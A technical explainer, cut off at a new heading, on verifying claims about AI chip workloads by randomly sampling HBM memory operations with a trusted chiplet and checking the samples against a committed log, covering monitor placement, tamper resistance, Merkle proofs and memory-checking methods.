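# Sampling an AI chip's memory traffic to verify claims about its workload

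## What would sampled memory operations be asked to prove?

Memory-traffic sampling is a method for checking what an AI chip has computed. A trusted device close to the chip would pick some of the chip's memory reads and writes at random and sign a record of each. An outside party would then compare those records with the operator's account of the work. The method belongs to the young field of AI verification, which looks for ways for companies and states to prove they follow AI rules without revealing their models, data or code. The method is so far only a design. *Guaranteeable Memory*, a poster by Petrie shown at a machine-learning conference in July 2025, proposed a small observing chip beneath the AI chip's memory. Longer reports by Petrie and others worked out other parts the check would need.

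Suppose the operator of a data centre tells a foreign government that its chips spent the past three months only serving an existing chatbot, meaning they answered users with a model whose training ended long ago. The government suspects that the chips were training a new and more capable model. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a mixed case in which a developer with its own data centre could claim to use 80% of its computing for serving and 20% for training, when the whole facility is working on one large training run. The building's address and the number of chips are the same either way. Testing the public chatbot would not settle the matter, because such tests miss whatever the operator keeps private (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*).

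In computer security terms, the prover operates the chips and makes claims about what they computed, and the verifier checks those claims without trusting the prover. The prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party. Drawing on arms control, Baker and colleagues argue that such checks are needed because a state that fears falling behind will not restrain its own AI work unless it can see that its rivals are doing the same. They add that by 2025, lawmakers in both the United States and China already appeared to be backing away from stricter rules on large-scale AI for fear of losing ground. Within one country, a cloud provider might serve as a trusted witness, but Petrie and Aarne note that there may be no one whom rival states would all allow to see so deeply into their AI programmes.

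### One matrix multiplication and its traffic

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a GPU or one of Google's TPUs. Its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the processor. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes HBM as vertically stacked memory chips with very wide data paths. HBM holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the intermediate results of a calculation) and other working data. Software runs the accelerator by launching kernels, which are programs that typically carry out one matrix multiplication or several fused steps.

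Take a single kernel that multiplies a block of activations X by a weight matrix W and writes the result, Y, back to memory. Each entry of Y is a sum of products:

Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ Xᵢₖ Wₖⱼ

Suppose X has 512 rows and 4,096 columns, W is 4,096 by 4,096, and every number takes two bytes. The kernel then reads about 34 megabytes of weights and 4 megabytes of activations, and writes 4 megabytes of new activations. Each read or write is a memory operation, with an address, a time and a value. If each operation moves 64 bytes (a size assumed for illustration) and every number crosses between the accelerator and HBM exactly once, this kernel performs 655,360 memory operations.

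Nobody could keep a complete record of this traffic. Petrie and Aarne put the memory bandwidth of an H100, a widely used Nvidia accelerator, at 3 trillion bytes per second, which at full rate comes to roughly 260 petabytes per chip per day. They estimate that just encrypting and authenticating all of it would take about 11% of the chip's computing power. For comparison, they roughly guess that developers would normally tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost, or 5% if regulation required it.

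A description of the work takes far less space than the memory traffic. The workload log is the prover's record of which operations ran, on which data, in which order and at which memory addresses. A verifier can use it to build the compute graph, the ordered set of operations and data transfers that led to a result. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs about 10 kernels per second and that a kilobyte is enough to describe each, so the log would grow by 10 kilobytes per second. That looks low for kernels as small as the one above, which needs only 14 microseconds to move its 42 megabytes at the H100's bandwidth. A chip could run tens of thousands of such kernels per second, and the log would grow by tens of megabytes per second unless the prover abbreviated repeated steps. Even at that rate, the traffic would be tens of thousands of times larger than the log. The proposal exploits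 this difference in size. A verifier can use the fairly compact log and the starting data to predict the full stream of reads and writes, then test the prediction against a few entries from the stream.

### The check in five steps

Petrie describes a device that watches memory traffic and verifies random subsets of computations and data transfers. Petrie and Aarne describe the declared compute graph and the storage of hashes in hardware. Combining these ideas and applying them to single memory operations gives a five-step procedure.

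1. **Log.** The prover's software records every kernel. An entry for the example would give the addresses of X, W and Y, the type of operation, and its place in the order of events. Petrie and Aarne would let a developer either declare the whole computation in advance or declare each operation as it happens. The second way suits mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of many sub-networks, so that the path through the model depends on the data.

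2. **Commit.** The prover computes a hash of the log, a short string that in practice no other log would produce, and hands over the hash alone. This is a commitment: it fixes the record without revealing it. The prover has to commit before learning which operations the verifier will examine, since otherwise it could write a log to fit the sample.

3. **Select.** A guarantee processor, meaning a small, auditable processor that observes the accelerator, picks memory operations at random. It may do so while the work is running, provided that it discloses nothing until it holds the hash. Petrie and Aarne set out a similar scheme for network traffic, in which a secret random seed determines which blocks of data carry a genuine authentication code. They would keep the cryptographic hardware running constantly, so that its activity does not give the selection away.

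4. **Sign.** For each selected operation the guarantee processor records the address, the time and the value, and signs the record with a key held in hardware. A signed statement of this kind, about what a piece of hardware observed or ran, is an attestation. The signature ties the record to a particular device and exposes later changes to it. Whether the record was true in the first place depends on the device.

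5. **Compare.** The verifier finds the kernel that, according to the log, was using the sampled address at the sampled time, and checks the value. A read from W should return the corresponding weight of the declared model. A write to Y calls for recomputation, which means repeating the logged step from its inputs: here, one row of X, one column of W and a sum of 4,096 products.

In the disputed data centre, the log of a chatbot service would record that the weights W stay fixed between requests. If a sampled memory operation wrote new values to the addresses of W, it would contradict the log.

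The comparison needs the prover's most closely guarded data, including the weights, so where it happens matters. The guarantee processor could do it locally and report only a pass or a failure. Baker and colleagues describe another option, a "trusted cluster" of computers that the verifier supplies and secures while the prover controls what information may leave. The cluster could take in a great deal of data and release only a verdict.

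### Accurate declarations and complete ones

If a sample matches the log, the verifier has learned that one address held or received the expected value at one moment. The operator claimed that the chips *only* served an existing model, for three months, across the whole building. A framework that Baker and colleagues adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach to nuclear material helps show what else the verifier would need to establish. It starts from declarations, the prover's confidential reports of which large clusters it owns and how it uses them, and divides the verifier's task into four subgoals.

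| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | In the disputed data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The prover did the declared work as declared | The logged requests really ran on the named model |
| 1.B | The declared work has the properties that the rules require | The rules permit serving that model |
| 2.A | Declared clusters did no large undeclared work | No training ran on the same chips alongside the chatbot |
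| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters exist | The operator has no second site |

Memory samples bear most directly on 1.A, because a false log entry implies memory values that may differ from those the hardware samples. They help with 1.B indirectly. They could give the verifier reason to believe the log, but someone must still check whether the declared model, data and code comply.

For 2.A, much depends on what the verifier samples from. An older family of methods picks segments of the prover's declared training run and repeats them to see whether the results agree, so it can never sample a job that the prover left out of its declaration. A device that samples from all traffic between accelerator and memory can pick reads and writes from undeclared jobs as well as declared ones, and the log has to account for whichever it picks. This is the main attraction of sampling the traffic itself,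 but it applies only to undeclared work that passes through the memory under observation.

Sampling cannot meet Subgoal 2.B, because a chip that lacks the device and sits in a building the verifier does not know about supplies no samples. Baker and colleagues leave that problem to other methods, such as tracing chips from the factory onwards, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence.

By saying "only", the operator makes a claim about what did not happen, which individual observations cannot prove by themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes to verify such claims through compute accounting, a term Baker and colleagues also use. Guarantee processors would issue signed "receipts" for each piece of work, stating what data went in and how the chips processed them. If the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity,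 including idle time, and none of the listed work contributed to a forbidden training run, then no capacity is left over for one. Memory samples could support the individual receipts, but checking that the receipts account for all the capacity is a separate step that requires a trustworthy figure for the total.

Baker and colleagues conclude from their framework that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, since a prover with something to hide would choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If a verifier had a 99% chance of exposing a false declaration but a 30% chance of noticing undeclared work on the same chips, its chance of catching a determined violator would be nearer 30%. The rule is approximate because a prover might combine small violations of different kinds, so Baker and colleagues suggest a margin, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal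 at half the overall limit.

They also consider only large-scale use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They warn that small violations may be hard to tell from statistical noise with methods that rely on random sampling and approximation. The restriction to large-scale use matters little for the disputed data centre, since the government is worried about a training run that would fill a large part of the building. A brief job on a few chips would be much harder to rule out.

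### From snapshots to single reads and writes

The idea of checking a few random traces against a full account is older than the proposal to sample memory operations. Petrie and Aarne attribute one form of it to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit. In their summary, the hardware would take snapshots of an accelerator's memory at random times and keep the hashes. At an audit, the developer would produce snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and input data that explain how the memory got from one snapshot to the next. Petrie and Aarne find this fairly simple to build but burdensome to use, since it may expose sensitive information and take up much of skilled engineers' time. A snapshot records the state of memory, so the auditor has to reconstruct what the accelerator did between two snapshots, whereas a sampled memory operation is itself a small piece of that activity.

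*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) proposed a more ambitious arrangement, on which the later reports build. Each accelerator would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a "secure processor" that could inspect, encrypt or block whatever went in or out. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secret keys and permanently disable the accelerator. The memory would be inside the enclosure with the accelerator, so the processor would mainly monitor data crossing the enclosure's boundary, though it would also have access to some of the accelerator's internal state. The project included a demonstration unit, built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000, that was not intended to meet the full security requirements.

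By April 2025 the same group expected such hardware to settle less on its own. Petrie and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 overview that many safety properties are hard to define precisely enough to check automatically on the device, that authorities would therefore need to see at least some information, and that early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections. This favours methods in which the hardware supplies evidence and a verifier does part of the reasoning. The companion report by Petrie and Aarne contains the closest forerunner of memory sampling. In that scheme, the developer declares its compute graph, and the guarantee processor recomputes a randomly chosen portion of each result to check that it matches what the accelerator returned. An appendix lists modified HBM as one possible location for the necessary hardware.

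Petrie's poster at the Workshop on Technical AI Governance took up that option. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara, Kulp, Petrie and colleagues, made the broader case at the same workshop for hardware that reports verifiably on training, including the amount of compute used. Petrie's "guarantee chiplet", a small separate piece of silicon under the memory stack, would observe the reads and writes directly. It could attest to whole snapshots, to the instructions sent to the accelerator, or to the outcome of random checks on claimed work. Earlier designs could use the accelerator's own security features, but Baker and colleagues judge these unlikely to be robust in the current and next generation of chips. Petrie aims to make the attestation trustworthy even if the main accelerator die is not.

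## Which hardware could observe memory traffic, and who has to trust it?

The monitor's position largely determines how much traffic it can record and how many other components the verifier has to trust. Petrie would put the monitor, a "guarantee chiplet", as close to the memory as possible. HBM sits in several stacks in the same package as the accelerator die. Each stack has a base die at the bottom, a layer of logic that connects the memory chips above it to the accelerator. A guarantee chiplet beneath the stack could observe the address and value of every memory operation.

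### Beneath the memory stack

The chiplet would pick up the data signals themselves, so altered firmware on the main die could not make it record a value different from the one transmitted. The record gives less certainty about what the die does with a value after fetching it. Petrie and Aarne treat a record of the accelerator's instructions as proof of the computation only if the verifier trusts the accelerator to carry them out. With sampled values, the verifier does not need that trust, because it can recompute a result from its inputs.

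Petrie also says the position itself protects against tampering. The connections under a stack run inside the finished package, and trying to reach them would risk destroying memory the accelerator needs to work. A prover also could not easily make its own unmonitored stacks, because HBM is hard to manufacture. All leading accelerators use HBM, and Petrie expects the common standard to make one chiplet design compatible with several of them.

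Speed is a harder problem. Against the H100's 3 terabytes per second of HBM traffic, Petrie and Aarne give 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink (Nvidia's fast connection between neighbouring accelerators), and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the server and the wider network. A monitor at the memory has to keep up with more than 20 times as much data as one on the PCIe connection. Their 11% estimate for encrypting all HBM traffic comes from the same figures. They assume about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte and compare the total with the H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations per second:

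(3 × 10¹² × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 11%

The same calculation gives about 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe. All three figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and nobody has measured them on a working device.

A sampling chiplet would avoid nearly all of this overhead. At 64 bytes per operation, 3 terabytes per second is about 47 billion memory operations per second. If the chiplet sampled a thousand of them each second and wrote a 100-byte record of each, it would have only 100 kilobytes per second to authenticate, and it could sign one hash for a whole batch of records. Most of the engineering effort would go into watching a very fast connection without slowing it down.

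Checking results on the device would take more computing power. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor that can double-check one streaming multiprocessor, one of 192 similar compute units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. It would need roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power, enough to repeat about half a percent of its arithmetic, though they say less could be workable. If power consumption fell in the same proportion, the processor would draw about 6 watts beside a 1,200-watt accelerator. That is little for a server but a lot for a small piece of silicon under a stack of heat-sensitive memory.

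### One operation, several stacks

An H100 has five working stacks of HBM, and GPUs normally spread neighbouring blocks of data over all their stacks to use the full bandwidth. Each chiplet would therefore observe only part of the traffic. It would still observe the whole value in any single memory operation on the stack above it, because HBM moves data in small fixed blocks, typically of 32 bytes, and each block comes from one stack.

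Checking a kernel, however, would take data from more than one chiplet. If the 655,360 operations of the example matrix multiplication spread evenly over five stacks, each chiplet would observe 131,072 of them. Recomputing one entry of Y takes a row of X, which fills 128 operations, and a column of W, whose 4,096 numbers lie in 4,096 separate places if the software stores W row by row. About four-fifths of these inputs would pass through other stacks, so a chiplet that had sampled a write to Y could not check the value alone, even if it had kept everything it observed. The chiplets could exchange data over a protected connection, or each could sign its own samples and leave the comparison to a verifier with access to the log and the inputs. The second option allows simpler chiplets but requires something like the trusted cluster.

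Every stack would need a chiplet, because one unmonitored stack on an H100 would leave a fifth of the traffic unobserved. The chiplets' clocks would also have to be synchronized closely enough to match samples from different stacks to the same kernel, which lasts 14 microseconds in the example.

The log records the memory addresses that software uses, but a chiplet observes physical locations within its own stack. The accelerator's memory system converts the first into the second by rules that chip makers do not usually publish. A verifier would need that mapping to find the log entry for a sample, and the prover would have to commit to it along with the log. Petrie's design therefore removes the need to trust the accelerator die for the values, but it would still need some cooperation from the die's designer.

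### Custom base dies in HBM4

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne wrote that HBM had little or no reprogrammable computing ability of its own, though its makers were trying to add some. The base die does already contain logic, typically an HBM controller and a basic test engine, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Are You Ready For HBM4?*. The article also recommends monitoring HBM4, the newest generation, during normal operation so that operators can schedule repairs before a part fails. These monitors look for faults and would not identify a workload, but they give the industry a commercial reason to put observing circuits near the memory.

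Custom HBM goes further by letting the customer put its own logic in the base die. Synopsys' *UCIe Use Cases for Memory Applications in AI and HPC Systems* describes a version in which commands and data travel between the accelerator and the base die in packets. Guarantee logic in such a die could read both from the packets, which might make Petrie's separate chiplet unnecessary. Custom base dies make the idea more feasible than it was when every base die was a fixed product of the memory maker.

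Custom HBM also creates two problems. If each customer orders a different base die, somebody has to adapt and audit the guarantee logic for each one, and the shared HBM standard loses some of its value for verification. The customers may also be the companies that the verifier wants to check. SemiWiki, a trade site, reports that hyperscalers, which run the largest cloud data centres, may be the main drivers of custom HBM for now. For commercial reasons, it favours a standardised form that could serve several markets. A standard die would also suit an outside auditor better.

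### Other places to put the monitor

Some accelerators already contain processors that could do part of the job. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores on each GPU. Some run the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the server's main processor and has access to the entire GPU, including the memory controllers. A firmware update might turn such a core into a guarantee processor on chips already in use. Because the core is on the die, its readings would be hard to alter from outside.

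The verifier would, however, have to trust a closed design and the company that signs its firmware. Auditors would find it harder to confirm what firmware on a proprietary chip does than to examine a dedicated open-source processor. Petrie and Aarne add that the usual safeguard, letting a chip run only firmware signed by its manufacturer, does not completely withstand physical attack.

A device outside the accelerator could read HBM by direct memory access (DMA), which lets one component read another's memory without involving the programs running on the other. Nvidia supports DMA from third-party devices. The monitor could be a network card, a server management module or a device in a spare PCIe slot. Petrie and Aarne note that each tray of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack that links 72 Blackwell accelerators, has eight slots for PCIe drives and that operators may not use them all.

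DMA gives different evidence from the chiplet's. It returns the value an address holds at the moment of reading, which may have been written long before. In the time the example kernel takes to move its data, a device reading at 128 gigabytes per second could copy 1.8 megabytes, less than half of Y. Copying an H100's entire 80 gigabytes would take more than half a second, during which the accelerator could move 1.9 terabytes. A verifier could still use DMA to spot-check stored results if it read each one after the kernel had finished and before something else overwrote it. Petrie and Aarne warn that mistimed checks could create vulnerabilities, and they recommend measuring in detail when kernels run and when the contents of HBM change.

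A PCIe read of the memory passes through several physical components, and Petrie and Aarne think a sophisticated actor may be able to falsify it. They list how to increase confidence in such reads among the open research questions.

They prefer the network card among the external options. It already handles up to 100 gigabytes per second of traffic between servers, so it can observe that traffic directly, even if doubts remain about its DMA readings. Companies can also replace it without redesigning the accelerator, as Amazon does by using its own cards in NVL72 systems.

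| Position | What it could observe | What could make the reading false | Could it go on existing accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiplet beneath HBM | Every read and write to its own stack | A flaw or backdoor in the chiplet; a wrong address mapping | No, it needs a new package |
| Processor on the accelerator die | The chip's internal state, including its memory controllers | Faulty or altered firmware in a closed design | Possibly, through a firmware update from the manufacturer |
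| Network card | Traffic between servers; stored HBM contents through DMA | For DMA, any component between the card and the memory | Yes, with a replacement card or new firmware |
| Device in a PCIe slot | Stored HBM contents through DMA | Components along the route; the device is off the main data path | Yes, if a slot is free and the accelerator permits DMA |

No one has yet published a set of HBM operations sampled with any of these arrangements. The existing prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures electrical power at high resolution. Power readings are hard to falsify without physical changes and could help corroborate other evidence, but they contain no addresses or values to compare with a log.

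### What a signature establishes

A valid signature on a sample shows that someone with access to the device's secret key signed exactly those numbers. The verifier can conclude that the device reported them only by assuming that the key never left it. To conclude that the accelerator's memory carried the sampled value, the verifier must also assume that the device is in the accelerator the prover named, and that the device's sensor, clock and software work as designed. Cryptography alone cannot establish these assumptions. A signature also cannot show what the value was for or whether the operation belonged to the declared job.

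The key must be stored safely on the chip, so O'Gara and colleagues treat secure memory as an essential technology. This memory has to keep its contents when the power goes off and resist tampering, and ideally only one designated component could read or write it. The same memory could hold the device's record of the compute graph, but O'Gara and colleagues list both its reliability and its protection as needing further research.

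Petrie and Aarne observe that a state subject to verification might help design or manufacture the hardware and introduce subtle weaknesses that may be very hard to rule out. They suggest publishing the design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to put guarantee processors from three manufacturers on the same device, run the same instructions on each, and accept the majority result. This spreads trust across the manufacturers, but they concede that using more suppliers also increases the chance that one bad processor could sabotage the accelerator.

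The prover also has reason to distrust the device. A device beneath the memory could read the model's weights, and a hostile one might leak them or introduce errors that quietly damage a training run. Petrie and Aarne therefore want protection against surveillance and sabotage as well as cheating. They propose that updates to the device's software take effect only if an agreed number of parties sign them, so that neither a prover nor a verifier could alter the checks alone.

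Physical protection is weaker than the cryptography. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken those devices, although researchers did break an older IBM model. Even so, Petrie and Aarne judge that a nation-state can probably compromise the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that they find hard to estimate. They argue that verification can tolerate this if tampering leaves traces, because a state would then have to alter many devices without inspectors noticing, which is much harder than breaking into one in a laboratory. For sampling, this argument applies to violations that need thousands of accelerators, but one extracted key could still discredit every record from the device it came from.

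Sealing whole servers would also hinder repairs. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, with hardware problems causing 78% of the unexpected interruptions. A chiplet inside the accelerator's package would mostly avoid this problem, because technicians replace a faulty accelerator whole instead of opening its package. The verifier would have to track the replacements.

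### What confidential computing can attest today

Commercial processors already offer a form of attestation through confidential computing, which runs programs in an environment that is meant to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering them. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme from the company EQTY Lab in which hardware keys in the main processor and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start. They also sign a temporary key, which signs any data or code loaded later. An auditor with detailed logs can then check that a particular program ran in a particular environment.

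This evidence covers what went into the machine but includes no independent sample of the values that passed through HBM, so the auditor has to trust that the accelerator executed the software correctly. It also covers only work done in the protected mode, and an operator can run other software outside that mode.

When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia had released an early-access version that supported a single server with AMD or Intel processors. It did not yet work across several servers, and Nvidia did not claim it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers have forged attestations on a commercial enclave, the kind of protected environment these systems rely on. Petrie and Aarne think such software may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. Between states, they see it mainly as a stopgap that would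 need support from inspections, intelligence and additional sensors.

Confidential computing also doesn't fit easily with the external monitors. To protect the owner's data, the version that Petrie and Aarne examined blocked DMA from third-party devices, so Nvidia might have to change it before a plug-in monitor could read HBM. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) calls for the GPU to produce attested hashes of the data it exchanges with neighbouring GPUs in the server, but found that current confidential computing offered neither the interface nor the speed to do so. On an H100, the NVLink connection between GPUs carries less than a third as much data as HBM, so continuously hashing all memory traffic would be even more demanding.

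### Vendors and timetables

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object to dedicated monitoring hardware in general, and cite Petrie's HBM device as an example. They argue that a handful of vendors own the relevant silicon, and that trust in an international agreement cannot rest on any single firm's supply chain. They also think the hardware would arrive too late, because they estimate that it would take six to ten years to specify, verify, manufacture, certify and deploy custom silicon before regulators could use it. They propose zero-knowledge proofs instead, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

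The hardware proponents had addressed both points in 2025, before this objection appeared. Petrie and colleagues recommended an open-source guarantee processor that anyone could inspect, which might build on open security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. They also wanted companies to publish their own modules, including Nvidia's GPU System Processor. To save time, they proposed using current chips' attestation features and choosing designs that operators could retrofit to existing servers.

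Petrie and Aarne's timetable for fully integrated hardware is not much more optimistic than the critics'. They allow one to four years to add it to all leading accelerator designs. Using data on Nvidia chips from the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that the old generation then stays useful at the frontier for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work, so a manufacturer that had begun in April 2025, when the report came out, would complete the changeover between late 2028 and early 2033. They expect a retrofit or a firmware update to take two to four years if integration is straightforward.

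Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that open hardware would deal with the concentration of vendors, but they argue that it would take longer because states would have to agree on the design. This seems right for Petrie's chiplet, which depends on memory makers, accelerator designers and rival governments. The quicker retrofits, a plug-in device or a network card, do not solve the problem either, because they can inspect stored values but cannot pick individual reads and writes out of the traffic.

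The proposed alternative still needs trusted hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that without an independent witness, a trainer could invent a consistent set of records for computations that never took place. Their strongest version therefore includes network taps that the auditor owns. A passive tap on a cable is easier to trust than a chiplet inside someone else's accelerator, but they still list an open, formally verified tap that can keep up with the network as an unsolved problem. Their 36 months also lead only to a proof of concept, whereas the hardware estimates run to deployment across whole fleets, so comparing the headline figures directly overstates the difference in waiting time.

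## How is one sampled operation checked against the prover's log?

Even a chiplet that worked as intended would give the verifier only a signed statement that a certain block of memory received or returned 64 bytes at a certain moment. To turn this into evidence about a workload, the verifier needs a response from the prover. They follow a common cryptographic pattern: the prover commits to its log, the verifier reveals the sample, and the prover then opens the relevant part of the log, which means disclosing that part and proving that it belongs to the committed log.

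The opened entry must then account for an operation at the sampled address and time. The value it implies must agree with the sampled value and follow from the inputs the entry names. If the prover can't produce an entry, the chip moved data that the log leaves out.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes the same kind of check for data that enters and leaves a cluster over the network. The verifier keeps a pool of hashes of that traffic and later picks one. The prover looks up which prompts and outputs went into it and sends them to a verification facility, which reproduces the exact stream of network frames (150 of them in the paper's example) and hashes it again. An earlier version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), lists Petrie's chiplet among the on-chip alternatives. Because a memory sample contains the value itself, the verifier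 can see how far a recomputed number is from the recorded one, while a hash shows only whether every bit of the reproduced traffic is right.

### Opening a single entry

The prover commits to its log with a Merkle tree, which lets it prove that one entry belongs to the log without disclosing the others. With a single hash of the whole log, it would have to disclose every entry. To build the tree, the prover hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This hash, called the root, is the commitment. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the prover supplies the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the commitment.

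The proofs stay short even for a very large log. At Petrie and Aarne's rate of 10 kernels per second, 100,000 accelerators would log about 7.8 trillion kernels in three months. The tree would have 43 levels, so each proof would need 43 hashes of 32 bytes each, or less than 1.4 kilobytes. The prover should add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Log entries are often predictable, and without the random number a verifier could guess the contents of a neighbouring entry, hash the guess and compare it with the hash in the proof.

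### Recomputing 64 bytes

Suppose the sampled operation is a 64-byte write, and the prover logged it as part of a matrix multiplication, Y = XW. The numbers are in BF16, a two-byte format common in AI, so the write holds 32 neighbouring entries from one row of Y. The inner dimension (the length of a row of X and of a column of W) is 16,384, so each entry of Y is a sum of 16,384 products.

On their own, the 32 numbers prove almost nothing, because they could have come from either training or serving, and from a huge range of inputs. A column of W contains 16,384 weights but determines only one of the 32 outputs, so a great many different columns would give the same result.

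The verifier can learn more by repeating the calculation, which takes one row of X and 32 columns of W:

(1 + 32) × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 1,081,344 bytes ≈ 1.08 MB

32 × 16,384 × 2 operations = 1,048,576 ≈ 1.05 million multiplications and additions

The arithmetic is trivial for any modern processor. Obtaining the data is the larger burden, because the verifier needs almost 17,000 times as many bytes as it sampled. *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025) describes a fixed 32-byte HBM interface. With that interface, a chiplet would record this write as two operations of 16 outputs each, and checking one would take 0.56 MB of inputs and half the arithmetic.

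If the recomputed numbers agree with the sample, allowing for differences in rounding, the entry is consistent with what the hardware recorded. Some samples are less informative than others. A block of zeros, for example, could come from padding or freshly cleared memory and would match many possible entries.

### Authenticating the inputs

Recomputation shows that the output follows from the inputs the prover supplied, but the verifier still needs evidence that the chip used those inputs.

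Weights are easier to check because they are supposed to stay fixed for three months in the disputed data centre, so the prover could commit to the whole model once, using another Merkle tree. The tree's layout affects the size of the proofs. If W is 16,384 by 16,384, it occupies 537 MB. With a separate leaf for each 64-byte block, stored row by row, the 32 columns would be spread across 16,384 leaves, and their proofs would add 4.7 MB of hashes. If each leaf instead held a strip of 32 complete columns, the proof would need nine hashes, or 288 bytes. In a training run, the weights change at every step, so the prover would need a new commitment each time.

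Activations are harder to check because they exist only briefly and nobody could archive them all. The prover would have to regenerate X by replaying the log from something it had kept, such as the users' prompts. To tie the replay to the original run, it could hash the activations as the chip produced them, though this would slow the run. Without those hashes, the verifier would have to recompute X as well. If X came from multiplying by another matrix of the same size, computing one row of X would require that entire matrix and 537 million operations, 512 times as many as the original check. Each further step back adds more work, until the verifier reaches data the prover has already committed to.

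The replay also has to connect the steps correctly. Blum, Evans and colleagues (1991) studied a similar problem in *Checking the correctness of memories*, where a checker has a small amount of reliable memory and an adversary controls the rest. The memory is correct if every read returns the last value written to that address. Under this rule, if kernel 900 in the log reads an address last written by kernel 899, it must read the value that kernel 899 wrote. Baker and colleagues warn of "glue-ing", in which a prover presents segments of different training runs as consecutive parts of one. The rule helps to expose this, because the first reads of the second segment must return what the first segment left in memory.

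*How Efficient Can Memory Checking Be?* distinguishes online checkers, which report a fault as soon as it occurs, from offline checkers, which report it only after a long sequence of operations. Merkle trees allow online checking, but each access requires checking a whole path through the tree. For 80 gigabytes of HBM in 64-byte blocks, the path has about 30 levels, which is far too many to check at 47 billion memory operations per second. A better design would not remove this problem. The same paper proved that the number of extra accesses must grow almost as fast as the logarithm of the memory's size for all checkers of the kind then known, and Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa later proved the first general tight lower bound.

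Offline checking suits an audit better because the verifier examines the log afterwards. In *Offline Authentication of Untrusted Storage*, Clarke, Gassend and colleagues strengthened Blum's offline method against an active adversary. The checker stores a time beside each value and keeps two running records, one of everything it has written and one of everything it has read back. Each item in these records consists of an address, a value and a time. Before overwriting a block, the checker reads the old contents, and after reading a block, it writes the contents back with a new time. At the end it reads the whole memory once, and the two records should then contain the same items.

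Suppose address 7 receives the value 5 at time 1 and the value 9 at time 2. The checker reads back (7, 5, 1) when it overwrites the 5. If a later read wrongly returns the old item, then (7, 5, 1) appears twice among the reads but only once among the writes, and (7, 9, 2) never appears among the reads. Jolt, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, relies on the same technique. Its documentation, a16z crypto's *Read-write memory (registers and RAM)*, adds that with writable memory the checker must also confirm that each value was written before it was read.

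### Multiset hashes and PAL\*M

The two running records would soon become too large to keep, so the checker stores a multiset hash of each. A multiset is a collection in which repeats count but order does not. Clarke, Devadas and colleagues, in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*, showed how to reduce such a collection to a short string and update it as new items arrive. Suh, Clarke and colleagues, in *Hardware Mechanisms for Memory Integrity Checking*, proposed that a secure processor keep these hashes for all its memory reads and writes, using very little trusted storage on the chip. That would cover every operation, but it would show only that the memory returned the right data, not that the processor was running the declared program.

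A recent use in AI comes from Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, who built a system that attests to properties of language models and the data behind them. Training software usually picks records from a dataset in random order, and the dataset may be too large for protected memory. The system therefore hashes each record as the software loads it from the untrusted disk. The combined hash of a collection M is

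MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

where h turns a record b into a number in a finite field and M_b counts how often b occurs. Multiplication gives the same result in any order. To detect an adversary who swaps records around, the system attaches each record's index before hashing it.

On a server with an Intel processor and an H100, Chantasantitam and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 in 425 minutes with this protection and 401 minutes without it. The overhead was much higher for lighter work, such as computing statistics on the same dataset, which took 577 minutes instead of 332. Hashing each record took a nearly constant 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds because it required arithmetic with a 2,048-bit prime, so the relative overhead depended on how much other work the record needed.

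Those speeds suit dataset records but not memory traffic. Hashing everything that passes through an accelerator's HBM, at 47 billion operations per second, would take over 100 million processor cores running this code. The prototype is in Python, and specialised hardware or a different construction would be faster, but the gap is very wide. Unlike Petrie's chiplet, the system also requires trusting the GPU, and its threat model excludes physical attacks such as inserting a device on the memory bus.

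A sampling device could apply the memory-checking rule to a few addresses instead. If it followed one block in a million on an H100, it would watch 1,250 blocks and need 80 kilobytes of its own storage to hold the latest value of each. Every value those blocks held would then have to follow from the log.

### Checking a whole matrix product

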